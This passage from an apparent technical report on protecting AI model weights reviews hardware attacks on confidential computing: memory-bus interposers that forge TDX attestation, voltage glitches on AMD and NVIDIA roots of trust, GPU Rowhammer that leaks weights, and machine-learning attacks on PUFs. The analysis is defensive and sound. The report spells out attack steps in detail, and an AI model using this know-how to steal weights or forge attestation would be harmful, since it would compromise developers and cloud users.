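In the second attack, the researchers forged the measurement of a virtual machine they had started, and the stronger mode did not stop them. They could load any program into this machine, including one with a backdoor. The page that stores the measurement is encrypted with the machine's own key, so the altered page table let them write to it in plaintext. They replaced the measurement with that of a trusted program. When the machine requested an attestation report, the TDX module returned a valid one containing the false value.

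The second attack is the greater threat to model weights. The attacker does not have to find a victim that has already loaded the model, because the forged machine can request K from the key server and pass every check. The attacker also does not need to steal a signing key, because Intel's own attestation system signs the report. As with TEE.fail, the attacker could carry out the attack on a server in their own building.

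De Meulemeester and colleagues have shown less on AMD. They say DDRop can interfere with virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP through the functions a hypervisor normally uses to move protected memory. They forged the measurement and made the switch to debug mode only on TDX. This difference is weak evidence that AMD's design is safer, because SEV-SNP also lacks freshness, and Battering RAM had already falsified SEV-SNP's attestation on older memory.

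### Are physical attacks a fair test?

Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as flaws in their products. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy against someone with physical access and no protection against tampering or replay, so it did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the later attack does not change the company's view that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail.

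*AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer* (2026) defends this position, arguing that the attacks confirm the makers were right to exclude physical access from the threat model. It also acknowledges that one company usually owns the hardware and operates the hypervisor. SEV-SNP's threat model treats that company as trusted with the building but not with the software.

This split makes sense against some attackers. An intruder who breaks in over the network, or an administrator who works from another city, may control the hypervisor but cannot reach the rack. The split fails if the company itself wants the weights, because it can send a technician to its own server.

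The researchers object that manufacturers and cloud providers sell the technology as protection from the cloud provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues say confidential computing is meant to keep data safe "even from the cloud provider". Sales material supports their objection. Intel (2026) advertises "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads", and Google assures its TDX customers that they are protected even from Google. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes exaggerated promises by large and small companies that use TEEs.

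Intel's technical documents are also less clear about which attacks are out of scope than its replies suggest. The threat model in its TDX white paper includes an adversary who taps the memory link but excludes physical replay. That exclusion covers DDRop but not TEE.fail, which only reads data. Intel puts interposer attacks out of scope by citing a 2021 paper about SGX, which a TDX customer might not have read.

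AMD's decisions to issue fixes seem to depend on more than its threat model. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a different physical attack, on the security processor's firmware. AMD says this attack is also outside the threat model, yet it released updates as an extra precaution. A firmware update could help against that attack, but it cannot add freshness to the memory encryption, and Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot update its encryption engine through microcode.

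The researchers' case also has limits. Both DDR5 attacks need physical access and control of the host's software. A large cloud provider may give these to different people, so a technician working alone might fail. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that an interposer attack in a large data centre would be "loud", because someone has to bring equipment past armed guards and biometric locks, install it on a live server and retrieve the data. This description fits TEE.fail better than DDRop, which uses a small board and needs only one visit.

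The same analysis quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025. Glaze calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad idea, and thinks the technology's purpose is to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive. A provider that stole from its customers would also risk its whole business if one employee spoke out. A $159 device lowers the technical expense of getting the data, but the provider would still be risking its reputation.

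The makers' position is workable for a developer that trusts its cloud provider as a company and worries about intruders or individual administrators, but not for one that wants protection from the provider, or from a government that can order the provider to open a server. Even the first developer needs to know that the chip is in the provider's building. An ordinary TDX report does not show this, so a key server that relies on the report alone could send K to a machine somewhere else.

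### What would keep an interposer out?

No single measure stops both DDR5 attacks on existing processors. The table compares the main options.

| Measure | What it adds | Who or what can still get past it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, locked cages and a rule that nobody enters alone | Keeps strangers and lone technicians away from the server | The provider itself, or insiders working together | Extra staff and slower repairs |
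| Tamper sensors on the server's case | Raise an alarm, or cut power, when someone opens it | Anyone who can suppress the alarm, or who has a real repair as cover | False alarms, and an inspection after each repair |
| A list of approved processors | Refuses reports from a server in the attacker's own building | An insider with access to an approved server | Records for every processor |
| TDX's cryptographic integrity mode | Blocks DDRop's debug attack and helps against Battering RAM | TEE.fail, and DDRop's forged measurement | A recent Intel processor |
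| Memory encryption with freshness | Detects dropped and replayed writes | Attacks on the processor itself | New hardware, and some memory and speed |

A cage can keep a provider's ordinary staff away from servers that a developer owns and keeps in rented space. It gives less protection to a developer that rents virtual machines, because the provider's technicians need access to the hardware. RAND's SL4 rule requires even two people together to get further approval before they can reach the server, which would also make it harder for a technician and an administrator to combine their access.

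Tamper sensors are useful only if the alarm reaches someone independent of the attacker. If the provider's software carries the alarm, a dishonest provider can block it. A better arrangement would cut the server's power when the case opens, which erases the memory, and then keep the machine off the approved list until two people have inspected it. Even this would not reveal an interposer installed during shipping, before the sensor was active.

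Lists of approved machines are meant to stop an attacker who uses a private server. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to specific processors in places known to be secure. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a more automatic check. The user compares the TEE's report with a second report from a security chip that the cloud provider has certified, and if the two match, the machine is on the provider's premises. The paper acknowledges that the user must then trust the provider's physical security as well. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also proposes that an organisation vouch for its machines.

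Intel has published a similar standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a server's owner signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls this the most important near-term development, but notes that the tools had not shipped and that AMD had announced no equivalent. At that time, TDX reports from Google's cloud carried no Google signature showing where the processor was, whereas Microsoft's cloud provided a signed statement.

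All these checks prove who holds the machine, so their value depends on that party's honesty. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a design for checking confidential software, recommends a host with no reason to cheat either side, such as a cloud provider. Such a host is harder to find for AI weights, because several of the largest cloud companies also develop their own models.

Only new hardware would remove the weakness. If the processor mixed a changing counter into the encryption, the same value would no longer produce the same ciphertext, so the dictionary in TEE.fail would not work. If it also verified the counters, it would detect the missing writes in DDRop. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes a way to protect the link between processor and memory against tampering and replay with less overhead, even when the attacker can reach the memory modules. It does not address what an attacker could learn from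 memory addresses, power use or electromagnetic signals. Intel and AMD cannot add such protection to processors they have already sold, so today's servers will remain vulnerable to interposers for as long as they are in use.

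## Can the chip's own root of trust be broken by induced faults?

Someone who can disturb a chip's power supply can break its root of trust. Researchers did this in 2021 to AMD's server processors and to an NVIDIA chip used in cars. In November 2026 an engineer used the same method to get around the fuses in the GPU die (the piece of silicon) inside NVIDIA's A100. These attacks make correct code run incorrectly, so they don't need a bug in the code. An attacker without physical access can also cause faults in some GPUs' memory by running a program on them. None of these attacks took weights from a GPU in confidential mode.

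### How a short voltage drop defeats a check

A chip works correctly only within a certain range of voltage, temperature and clock speed. Fault injection briefly pushes it outside that range, usually with a voltage drop called a glitch. If the drop is large enough to disturb the chip but not to crash it, the processor may misread a bit or skip an instruction and then keep running.

A single induced error can be enough to break the root of trust. Suppose a boot program compares the hash of the next program with a stored value and stops if they differ. If a glitch makes the processor skip the instruction to stop, it runs the attacker's program.

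Boot code is exposed because it runs before the operating system and any monitoring software. It also does nearly the same thing at the same time after every reset, so an attacker can learn when to inject a fault. If an attempt fails, the attacker resets the chip and tries again. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, equipment that can make a thousand attempts an hour needs about an hour on average.

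*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) says that smartcard makers were already defending against induced faults around 2000, but that makers of larger chips seem to have ignored the danger.

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes how earlier researchers extracted keys from SGX enclaves on Intel processors by lowering the voltage through a software interface. Blocking that interface did not prevent such attacks, because VoltPillager sent the same commands over wires connected to the voltage regulator. These attacks disturbed the protected program itself, whereas Buhren and colleagues targeted the root of trust.

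### AMD's security processor

When the security processor in an AMD server chip starts, its fixed program loads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard and checks the key's hash against a value in read-only memory. It then uses that key to check the signatures on later firmware.

Buhren and colleagues put their own public key on the flash chip and glitched the hash comparison. When the glitch worked, the processor accepted their key, and with it any firmware they had signed.

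The equipment was a microcontroller for about $30 and a flash programmer for about $12. The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, all the generations that supported SEV at the time. Preparing a Zen 3 server took less than four hours, after which the attack ran by itself. In the final series of tests on Zen 3, six of 4,653 attempts succeeded, or about one in 776. At just over three seconds per attempt, the expected wait for a success is about 40 minutes. The paper reports an average of 46.5 minutes for Zen 3 and 13.5 minutes for Zen 1.

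A malicious administrator could use this to install altered firmware on the server that runs the victim's virtual machine. On a Zen 2 server, the researchers changed AMD's firmware so that it decrypted a guest's memory on request, even when the guest had prohibited debugging. Attestation still passes, because the guest's measurement does not cover the security processor's firmware. The administrator needs physical access to only one server, and it need not be the one the victim is using, because a cloud operator can move a guest to a machine prepared earlier. The microcontroller is small enough to leave inside the case, where it can repeat the glitch each time the server starts.

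The second way is to steal the secrets from which a processor derives its signing keys and use them to forge attestation reports. The attacker can do this at home on any processor of the right generation, as with TEE.fail four years later, and the forged report can meet every condition for releasing K.

AMD had tried to limit the damage from stolen keys by tying SEV-SNP's signing key to firmware versions. In simplified form, with one firmware component, the chip derives the secret for version v as

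s_v = H^(255−v)(s₂₅₅)

where s₂₅₅ comes from the fuses and the exponent means applying the hash function H that many times. Firmware of version 3 can hash its secret once more to get the secret for version 2. It cannot get the secret for version 4, because reversing H is infeasible.

But the version number is only a label in the firmware's header. Buhren and colleagues labelled their own program 255, the highest possible version, and the fixed boot program gave it the matching secrets. They used these secrets to derive their Zen 3 processor's signing keys for every combination of firmware versions. A key server that requires the latest firmware would accept a report signed with one of these keys.

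They suggest deriving the secret from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number, much as NVIDIA's H100 does for its attestation key. An attacker's program would then receive a different secret, which would be useless for forging reports. But every harmless update would also change the key.

### The hidden loader in NVIDIA's Tegra X2

The Tegra X2 is an NVIDIA chip that Tesla used for its Autopilot and Mercedes-Benz for its infotainment system. Bittner and colleagues found that the chip's boot program contains a hidden loader that NVIDIA uses for testing. The loader runs code sent over a serial connection without checking a signature. Fuses disable the loader in finished products, but the boot program still has to read those fuses and act on the result.

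The researchers induced a fault during that decision. They first succeeded after about eight hours of automated searching. Once they knew the right timing, they could open the loader in less than ten seconds, and usually in less than two. Their code then ran with the highest privileges and copied out the protected boot program and the keys. They used the keys to decrypt the next stage of NVIDIA's software.

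This attack also required physical access, since the team had to remove parts from the circuit board and solder on a transistor. An attacker could leave such a device in place to repeat the glitch at every boot. Bittner and colleagues learned much of the design from leaked source code for earlier Tegra chips. An employee of the chip maker could start with the same knowledge.

### What the makers changed

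NVIDIA repeated the Tegra experiment and confirmed that the X2 and earlier chips were vulnerable. It said all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. For chips already in use, it suggested that device makers cover the sensitive parts with tough epoxy or metal shields and build capacitors into the circuit board to smooth out voltage drops. Bittner and colleagues point out that an attacker targeting a single device could move the chip to their own board.

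New chips can include better defences. NVIDIA has patented a detector in which circuits on separate power supplies monitor one another's voltage. Software can also check an important condition twice, and can represent "yes" and "no" by values that differ in many bits. If "no" is 01011010 and "yes" is 10100101, a fault has to flip all eight bits to change the answer, whereas it has to flip only one if they are 00000000 and 00000001. The leaked code for the Tegra X1+, an updated version of the X2's predecessor, contained most of these software defences, but the X2 did not. Both teams expect such measures to make faults rarer but not eliminate them.

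It is less clear what AMD changed. Buhren and colleagues gave AMD their setup and code, but said it could not easily fix processors it had already sold. AMD's later firmware updates, which address other attacks, cannot change a program in read-only memory. The 2021 experiments do not show whether Zen 4 and Zen 5 resist the glitch, and an attestation report does not show whether a chip has voltage sensors.

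A developer can at least refuse processor generations known to be vulnerable. Buhren and colleagues note that AMD uses a different root key for each generation, so a key server can reject all Zen 3 processors by not accepting their root certificate. This also blocks forged reports from a Zen 3 processor in someone's home.

### The fuses in the A100's die

NVIDIA has used the A100's die, called GA100, in almost 20 products. It blows fuses to turn off faulty parts and, in cheaper models, working parts too. One of these cheaper models is the CMP 170HX, a card for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Its common version offers 8 gigabytes of memory, although the package contains about 80.

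An engineer who goes by Kate unlocked the rest. Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, reports that a glitch on the GA100 lets an operator blow arbitrary fuses long after the chip has left the factory. Nobody can practically restore a blown fuse, but the glitch is still useful because blowing some of the GA100's fuses removes restrictions.

Suppose a fuse reads 0 when intact and 1 when blown. An attacker who can blow fuses gains memory if 1 means "turn this memory on", but can only lose it if 1 means "keep this memory off". Kate argues that a secure design uses only fuses of the second kind.

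The attack needs soldering and a small add-on board. Ernicke's *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* reports that it takes one to 48 hours of repeated attempts, the changes are permanent, and a mistake can ruin the card. Nine of the ten cards tested reached 80 gigabytes, and the tenth reached 64. The headline of Leong (2026), *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, puts the cost at $8, which does not include the card. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* compares the card's $2,500 price with $20,000 for an A100.

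Kate also turned on more of the die's computing units than NVIDIA enables in the A100. An unlocked card reached 85.9 trillion operations a second, against 72.5 trillion for a retail A100. The claim that the unlocked card is faster than an A100 rests on a single benchmark, according to the headline of *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026). The extra memory is better established, because Ernicke reports that Kate tested it with real programs for serving AI models.

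Kate told NVIDIA's security team about the weakness before publishing it. Kate made it public partly because another researcher had found it independently.

### A second way in, through signed firmware

Two months earlier, another group had unlocked 64 gigabytes on the same kind of card without inducing a fault. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), a talk at a German hacker conference, traces the attack to two mistakes by NVIDIA.

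The first mistake was in the encryption. NVIDIA shipped each piece of firmware in a production version and a test version, with different keys. The encryption was deterministic and ignored a block's position, so the empty space at the end of the test firmware appeared as a repeating pattern. The group knew that this ciphertext stood for zeros, so they could use it to check guesses at the key. The correct key was a simple rearrangement of a well-known constant from MD5, an old hash function.

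Once the test firmware was decrypted, the group could read how it worked. They found the second mistake, an overflow, which is a bug that lets too much input overwrite neighbouring data, and used it to take control of the program. KOCPC, a technology site, reports that researchers loaded NVIDIA's own signed bootloader, exploited an overflow in it and gained access to registers that override the fuses. They could then change the card's settings without blowing any fuses.

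The signature check worked as designed throughout, but it verified only that NVIDIA had written the bootloader, so it could not rule out bugs in the code.

Krohn concluded that firmware, not fuses, imposed the limits on memory and computing. Kate's further 16 gigabytes suggest that fuses imposed some of these limits too.

In these attacks, fuse-based restrictions failed on the GA100, a die that powered many of the world's AI data centres. This does not show that newer GPUs leak weights, because the GA100 predates confidential computing on GPUs, and the attackers were trying to get more memory and speed from cards they owned, not to steal someone else's secrets.

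A similar weakness in a newer GPU would be serious, but blowing fuses would not by itself reveal the identity key stored in them. If an attacker changed bits of that key, it would no longer match the certificate NVIDIA issued, and the GPU would fail attestation. A fuse that reopened a test function, like the hidden loader in the Tegra X2, would be more dangerous. It is unknown whether Hopper or Blackwell chips have such a fuse or can withstand a glitch. NVIDIA's 2021 assurance covered Tegra chips, not data-centre GPUs.

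### Faults that a program can cause

Rowhammer is an attack that causes faults using only software. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row rapidly enough, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. Ordinary access rules do not stop this because the program never accesses those neighbouring rows directly.

An attack in 2025 used this to corrupt models in a GPU's memory and make them less accurate. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) went further and took control of all the memory on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud providers also rent out. The attacker needs only ordinary user permission to run programs on the GPU.

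GPUBreach targets the GPU's page tables, as DDRop does page tables on Intel's TDX. Suppose an entry in one of the attacker's page tables points to page 5, or 0101 in binary. If the first bit flips, the entry points to page 13, or 1101. If page 13 holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can edit that table to point anywhere in the GPU's memory.

The researchers first had to find bits that would flip. They tested part of the memory and found 34, nine of them suitable. The search took about three hours per suitable bit. The attack itself took less than 20 seconds, and they used it against four targets.

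| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| A server running a large language model | Leaked model weights from GPU memory |
| NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography | Recovered the full private key in 44 of 1,000 runs |
| NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations | Changed one instruction, which cut the accuracy of five image models from 57–80% to about 0.1% |
| NVIDIA's driver on the CPU | Gained full control of the computer |

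The third result matters for a model's integrity because the attacker altered the code that uses the weights. A developer who checks the weights for tampering would find them unchanged.

Lin and colleagues ran these attacks with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let memory repair a single wrong bit and usually detect two. On these cards, ECC uses about 6 per cent of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10 per cent. The researchers found two cloud providers that left it off by default on such cards.

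NVIDIA had been recommending error-correcting code (ECC) memory as a defence against Rowhammer, according to *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026). *GPUThor* (Lin and Qu, 2026) describes an attack that defeated ECC within months. It accesses the attacking rows more often than the decoy rows used to distract the memory's built-in defences. On four workstation GPU models, this produced between 500 and 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks. Many flips were too close together for ECC to correct. Two wrong bits can crash a program, and three can escape detection.

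*New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the GPUThor attack gained full control of the host computer. A Korean news report, *엔비디아 워크스테이션 GPU, ECC 뚫려 루트 권한까지…GPUThor 공격 공개* (송, 2026), says the attack also cut the time needed from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

### Do these faults reach data-centre GPUs?

These two attacks produced real bit flips only on cards with GDDR6 memory. The main data-centre GPUs for AI, including the A100 and H100, use HBM memory instead. Lin and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3. They also tried the L4, a data-centre card, but observed no flips, so they simulated them to test the last stage of their attack.

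This is weak grounds for confidence, because NVIDIA's security notice on Rowhammer suggests that Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. Attacks on ordinary computer memory have also spread from one type of memory to the next as researchers got around each new defence. Lin and colleagues reported their attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update the notice.

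A more lasting fix is for the driver to keep page tables away from users' data, so that no program can hammer the rows beside them. Another is for the GPU to attach a cryptographic check to each table entry and reject altered ones. Lin and colleagues say this check would stop their attack completely, whereas ECC only makes it harder.

Neither attack has been shown to work in confidential mode. Lin and colleagues list the mode's effect on GPUBreach as unknown, and note that the memory feature their attack needs is available in it. Weights appear to be stored unencrypted in the GPU's memory even in this mode, so memory encryption would not hinder the attack.

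The attacker would still have to run a program on the same GPU. In confidential mode, the GPU takes its work from the confidential virtual machine, so a cloud administrator outside that machine could not simply start such a program. A malicious software library inside the machine could, and so could another user whom the developer allowed to share the GPU. Rowhammer on a confidential GPU would therefore be mainly a supply-chain threat, which a developer can reduce by keeping untrusted code off any GPU that holds the weights.

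## Do physical unclonable functions make a stronger root?

A physical unclonable function (PUF) can hide a chip's secret better than fuses do while the chip is switched off. Once the chip is running and using the secret, most of that advantage disappears. The attacks on servers described so far all worked on running machines, so replacing the fuses with a PUF probably wouldn't have stopped any of them.

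### A key that nobody stores

A fuse keeps its value without power, so someone who steals a chip can open it in a laboratory and take their time searching for the key. A PUF should leave no key to find while the chip is off. Its circuit turns small manufacturing differences between transistors into a string of bits each time the chip powers up. The chip derives its key from that string and loses both when the power goes off. In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010) say more cautiously that such a key "may be harder to read out invasively" than one in ordinary permanent memory.

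Researchers divide PUFs by the number of inputs, or challenges, that the circuit accepts. A strong PUF accepts a huge number, and outsiders may see its outputs, or responses. A verifier records some challenge-response pairs in advance and later checks that the chip still produces them. The best-known example is the arbiter PUF. A weak PUF has one challenge or a few, and the chip keeps the response to itself and turns it into a key. The most common kind reads the start-up values of SRAM, the fast memory in nearly every chip. "Strong" and "weak" refer to the number of challenges, not to security, and attackers have broken arbiter PUFs with much cheaper equipment than they used on SRAM PUFs.

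Encrypting weights requires a key that comes out the same every time, so an SRAM PUF is the natural choice. An arbiter PUF is more useful for checking that a chip is genuine. Chip makers already sell PUFs for key storage. Becker, in *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (2015), names NXP and Microsemi, which both chose SRAM.

### Two signals in a race

In an arbiter PUF, two electrical signals race through a row of stages. Each bit of the challenge sets one stage: a 0 lets the signals go straight on, and a 1 makes them cross over. Manufacturing variation makes some paths slightly faster than others. A circuit at the end, the arbiter, reports which signal arrived first. A simple formula, the linear delay model, predicts the result:

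r = sign(w·φ(c)) = sign(w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ + wₖ₊₁)

- **c** is the challenge, with one bit cᵢ for each of the k stages.
- **r** is the response, +1 or −1.
- **w** is a list of k + 1 numbers that combine the delay differences in the stages. The manufacturing process fixes them, and they are the chip's secret.
- **φ(c)** is a list of k + 1 numbers that anyone can calculate from the challenge. Its entries are φᵢ = (1 − 2cᵢ)(1 − 2cᵢ₊₁)…(1 − 2cₖ), and the last entry is always 1.

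Each factor in φᵢ is −1 where the signals cross and +1 where they do not. The factors multiply because every later crossing turns an earlier lead into a lag.

A PUF with 64 stages has 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, about 18 billion billion, so nobody can record all the responses. But they all follow from only 65 secret numbers, and an attacker who estimates those numbers can predict the rest. Take a PUF with two stages and w = (3, −1, 1):

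| Challenge | φ(c) | w·φ(c) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | +1 |
| 10 | (−1, 1, 1) | −3 | −1 |
| 01 | (−1, −1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| 11 | (1, −1, 1) | 5 | +1 |

An attacker who sees the first response learns that w₁ + w₂ + w₃ is positive. The second response shows that −w₁ + w₂ + w₃ is negative. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives 2w₁, so w₁ must be positive, and the attacker has learned this without measuring a delay. The first three responses make +1 likely for the fourth, but not certain. In *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculate a 72 per cent chance of guessing correctly in a puzzle of the same form. Each further challenge-response pair narrows the range of possible values for w.

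### How many pairs an attacker needs

Rührmair and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method of machine learning, to find values of w that fit the observed pairs. For a PUF with k stages, they found that the number of pairs N needed to reach an error rate ε is roughly

N ≈ 0.5 × (k + 1) / ε

For 64 stages and a 5 per cent error rate, this gives 650 pairs. In the paper's test, 640 were enough, and the computation took a hundredth of a second. An impostor can pass with 5 per cent errors because a real chip of this kind changes about that share of its responses when its temperature and voltage vary.

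Designers had already proposed a defence, the XOR arbiter PUF, which sends the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs and combines their responses into a single bit. Rührmair and colleagues broke versions with up to six arbiters, but the computing time rose from minutes with four arbiters to more than a day with six. Using enough arbiters therefore seemed likely to keep attackers out.

Becker overcame this obstacle by measuring how often a response changes when the attacker repeats the same challenge. In the two-stage example, w·φ(c) is −1 for challenge 01 and 5 for challenge 11, so electrical noise of size 2 could reverse the first response but not the second. The attacker can therefore infer from an unstable response that the race was close, which narrows the possible values of w. In an XOR PUF, each arbiter adds its own instability to the combined response. The attacker can model one arbiter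 at a time and treat the others as noise, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of arbiters.

| Target | Pairs observed | Accuracy | Computing time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter PUF, 64 stages | 640 | 95% | 0.01 seconds | Rührmair and colleagues |
| Arbiter PUF, 64 stages | 18,050 | 99.9% | 0.6 seconds | Rührmair and colleagues |
| Four arbiters combined, 64 stages | 12,000 | 99% | 3.7 minutes | Rührmair and colleagues |
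| Six arbiters combined, 64 stages | 200,000 | 99% | 31 hours | Rührmair and colleagues |
| Commercial tag, four responses combined | 1,024 | 85.8% | About 40 seconds | Becker |
| Eight arbiters combined, 128 stages | 300,000 | 95.3% | 3.3 hours | Becker |
| 32 arbiters combined, 128 stages | 2 million | 83.6% | 60 hours | Becker |

All the rows except the commercial tag's come from simulated PUFs. Rührmair's group later repeated its attacks on real chips in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*. Hardly anyone could use the PUF in the last row, because it gave the same response to the same challenge only 64 per cent of the time.

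The commercial tag is the clearest demonstration. Its makers promoted it for access control, payments, and detecting counterfeit medicines and luxury goods. Becker collected the 1,024 pairs in 172 milliseconds by reading the tag four times. The model's accuracy of 85.8 per cent was enough because the tags were only 87.5 per cent reliable. Becker then loaded the model onto a programmable card that costs less than $25, and the supplier's test software accepted the card as a genuine tag.

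A chip can block this kind of attack by hashing the responses before they leave it. It must correct noise in the responses first, because a single wrong bit would change the whole hash. An attacker would then have to probe the raw responses inside the chip or find a side channel. *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels* introduced side-channel attacks on XOR arbiter PUFs and a related design.

### Defences since then

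Attackers have continued to model the harder PUFs that designers propose. Fei and colleagues give two examples. The Interpose PUF appeared in 2018 and was broken in 2020. A feed-forward PUF, in which the result of early stages influences later ones, appeared in 2020 and was broken in 2024. Both looked secure when their designers tested them against the attacks known at the time.

A proposal from March 2026 has the same weakness. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* describes a PUF with 32-bit challenges and responses. Decision trees learned the training pairs perfectly but predicted only about 50.4 per cent of the bits in new responses. XGBoost, a stronger method, predicted about 51.3 per cent, and neither predicted a whole response correctly. Both results are close to guessing, but both methods are general-purpose. The attacks on arbiter PUFs succeeded because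 the attackers first worked out a formula for the circuit. Until someone tries that on the new design, these results are little evidence that it would resist a determined attacker.

*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) adds that an attack's accuracy can mislead unless it is reported with the number of challenge-response pairs used. An attacker may predict the responses of two PUFs with 95 per cent accuracy, but need a thousand pairs for one and a billion for the other. Becker's equipment collected more than 5,000 response bits a second, so collecting a billion would take about two days and eight hours.

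Fei and colleagues try to measure security without choosing an attack. They simulate more than a million random PUFs of one design, keep those that match the challenge-response pairs an attacker has seen, and check how often these give the same responses to new challenges. Seeing a single pair made other responses of an arbiter PUF noticeably easier to guess. Feed-forward designs also leaked information, but less. The method needs a mathematical model of the design, and it becomes harder to apply as the attacker sees more pairs, because fewer simulated PUFs match them all. It tests a design better than one more failed attack does, but it has not produced a strong PUF that a developer could safely use to identify a server.

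### Turning noisy memory into a key

An SRAM PUF avoids modelling attacks because it has a single response and the chip does not reveal it. Each SRAM cell stores one bit in a pair of inverters, circuits that hold each other in their current state. When the power comes on, the slightly stronger inverter determines whether the cell settles at 0 or 1. Most cells settle the same way every time, but some vary. Li and Merchant (2026), in *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, survey designs of this kind and report that up to 9.6 per cent of the bits differ between readings of the same chip.

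An encryption key with one wrong bit is useless, so the chip must correct the errors. To do so, it keeps a second string, the helper data, in ordinary memory. The helper data doesn't need to be secret if the scheme is designed properly. In the simplest scheme, a repetition code, the chip spreads each key bit over several cells. The table shows this for a key bit of 1 and seven cells. As before, ⊕ gives 1 wherever two strings differ.

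| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Key bit, repeated seven times | 1111111 |
| First reading of the cells, x | 0110100 |
| Helper data, h = x ⊕ 1111111 | 1001011 |
| Later reading, x′, with two errors | 0100110 |
| x′ ⊕ h | 1101101 |
| Majority | 1 |

The chip recovers the right bit as long as no more than three of the seven cells are wrong. If each cell has a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance of four or more errors is

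35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.27%

That is small for one bit, but every bit of the key has to be right. For a 128-bit key, the chance that at least one bit fails is

1 − (1 − 0.0027)¹²⁸ ≈ 30%

A 256-bit key, the length of K in the earlier examples, would fail at about half of all starts, which is too often for a server. With 15 cells per bit, a 128-bit key fails about once in 230 starts, which is still too often, and needs 1,920 cells. Designers therefore use stronger error-correcting codes or select the most stable cells in advance.

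### What the helper data gives away

Helper data is harmless only if each cell is equally likely to start as 0 or 1. In the example, an attacker who reads h = 1001011 knows that the cells started as 1001011 if the key bit is 0, or as the opposite, 0110100, if it is 1. If each cell is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, both patterns are equally likely, so the attacker learns nothing about the key.

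Suppose that 70 per cent of the cells on this type of chip start as 0. The second possibility contains one more zero than the first, so it is 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as likely, and the attacker can guess that the key bit is 1 with 70 per cent confidence. If h were 1111101, the same reasoning would make the attacker almost 99 per cent confident.

The attacker's best guess for a key bit is right whenever most of its seven cells started as 0, which happens for 87 per cent of bits on average. The attacker would then get about 16 bits of a 128-bit key wrong, and would know which guesses were the least certain. A longer repetition code makes a biased PUF more reliable but also makes its key easier to guess. With 15 cells for each bit, there are fewer errors, but the attacker guesses 95 per cent of bits correctly.

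The usual remedy is a fuzzy extractor, which corrects the errors and then hashes the result into a shorter key. The hash spreads the remaining uncertainty over the whole key but cannot add any, so the designer has to start with enough unpredictable cells. Li and Merchant surveyed 37 PUF designs but cite only four for which anyone measured how much secrecy survived error correction or how much the helper data revealed.

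An attacker who can change the helper data as well as read it can alter a few bits, restart the chip and see whether it still produces a working key, which tells them something about the cells behind those bits. Delvaux and Verbauwhede (2013), in *Attacking PUF-Based Pattern Matching Key Generators via Helper Data Manipulation*, recovered keys by manipulating this data. Their target was an alternative to the fuzzy extractor, so the result does not carry over directly to every PUF. A designer should still make the chip reject altered helper data, because an administrator can often write to the memory that holds it.

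### Reading and copying an SRAM PUF

Attackers with physical access to a chip can read the memory cells directly. In *Invasive PUF Analysis* (2013), Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues did this with a laser aimed at the back of the chip. The laser heats one transistor at a time, which produces a tiny voltage that changes the chip's power consumption. The size of the change depends on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1. An amplifier picks up the difference, and a scan across the chip produces an image of the memory's contents. The team read about 500 bytes from one microcontroller and 900 from another, each in a single scan.

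The chip has to be at least partly powered during the scan, with its clock stopped. This matters for the central promise of a PUF, that a thief will find nothing in a switched-off chip, because the thief can connect the chip to a power supply. However, the microcontrollers had features of about 600 and 300 nanometres, and current AI chips have far smaller ones, so the experiments do not show that the same laser could tell neighbouring cells apart on an H100.

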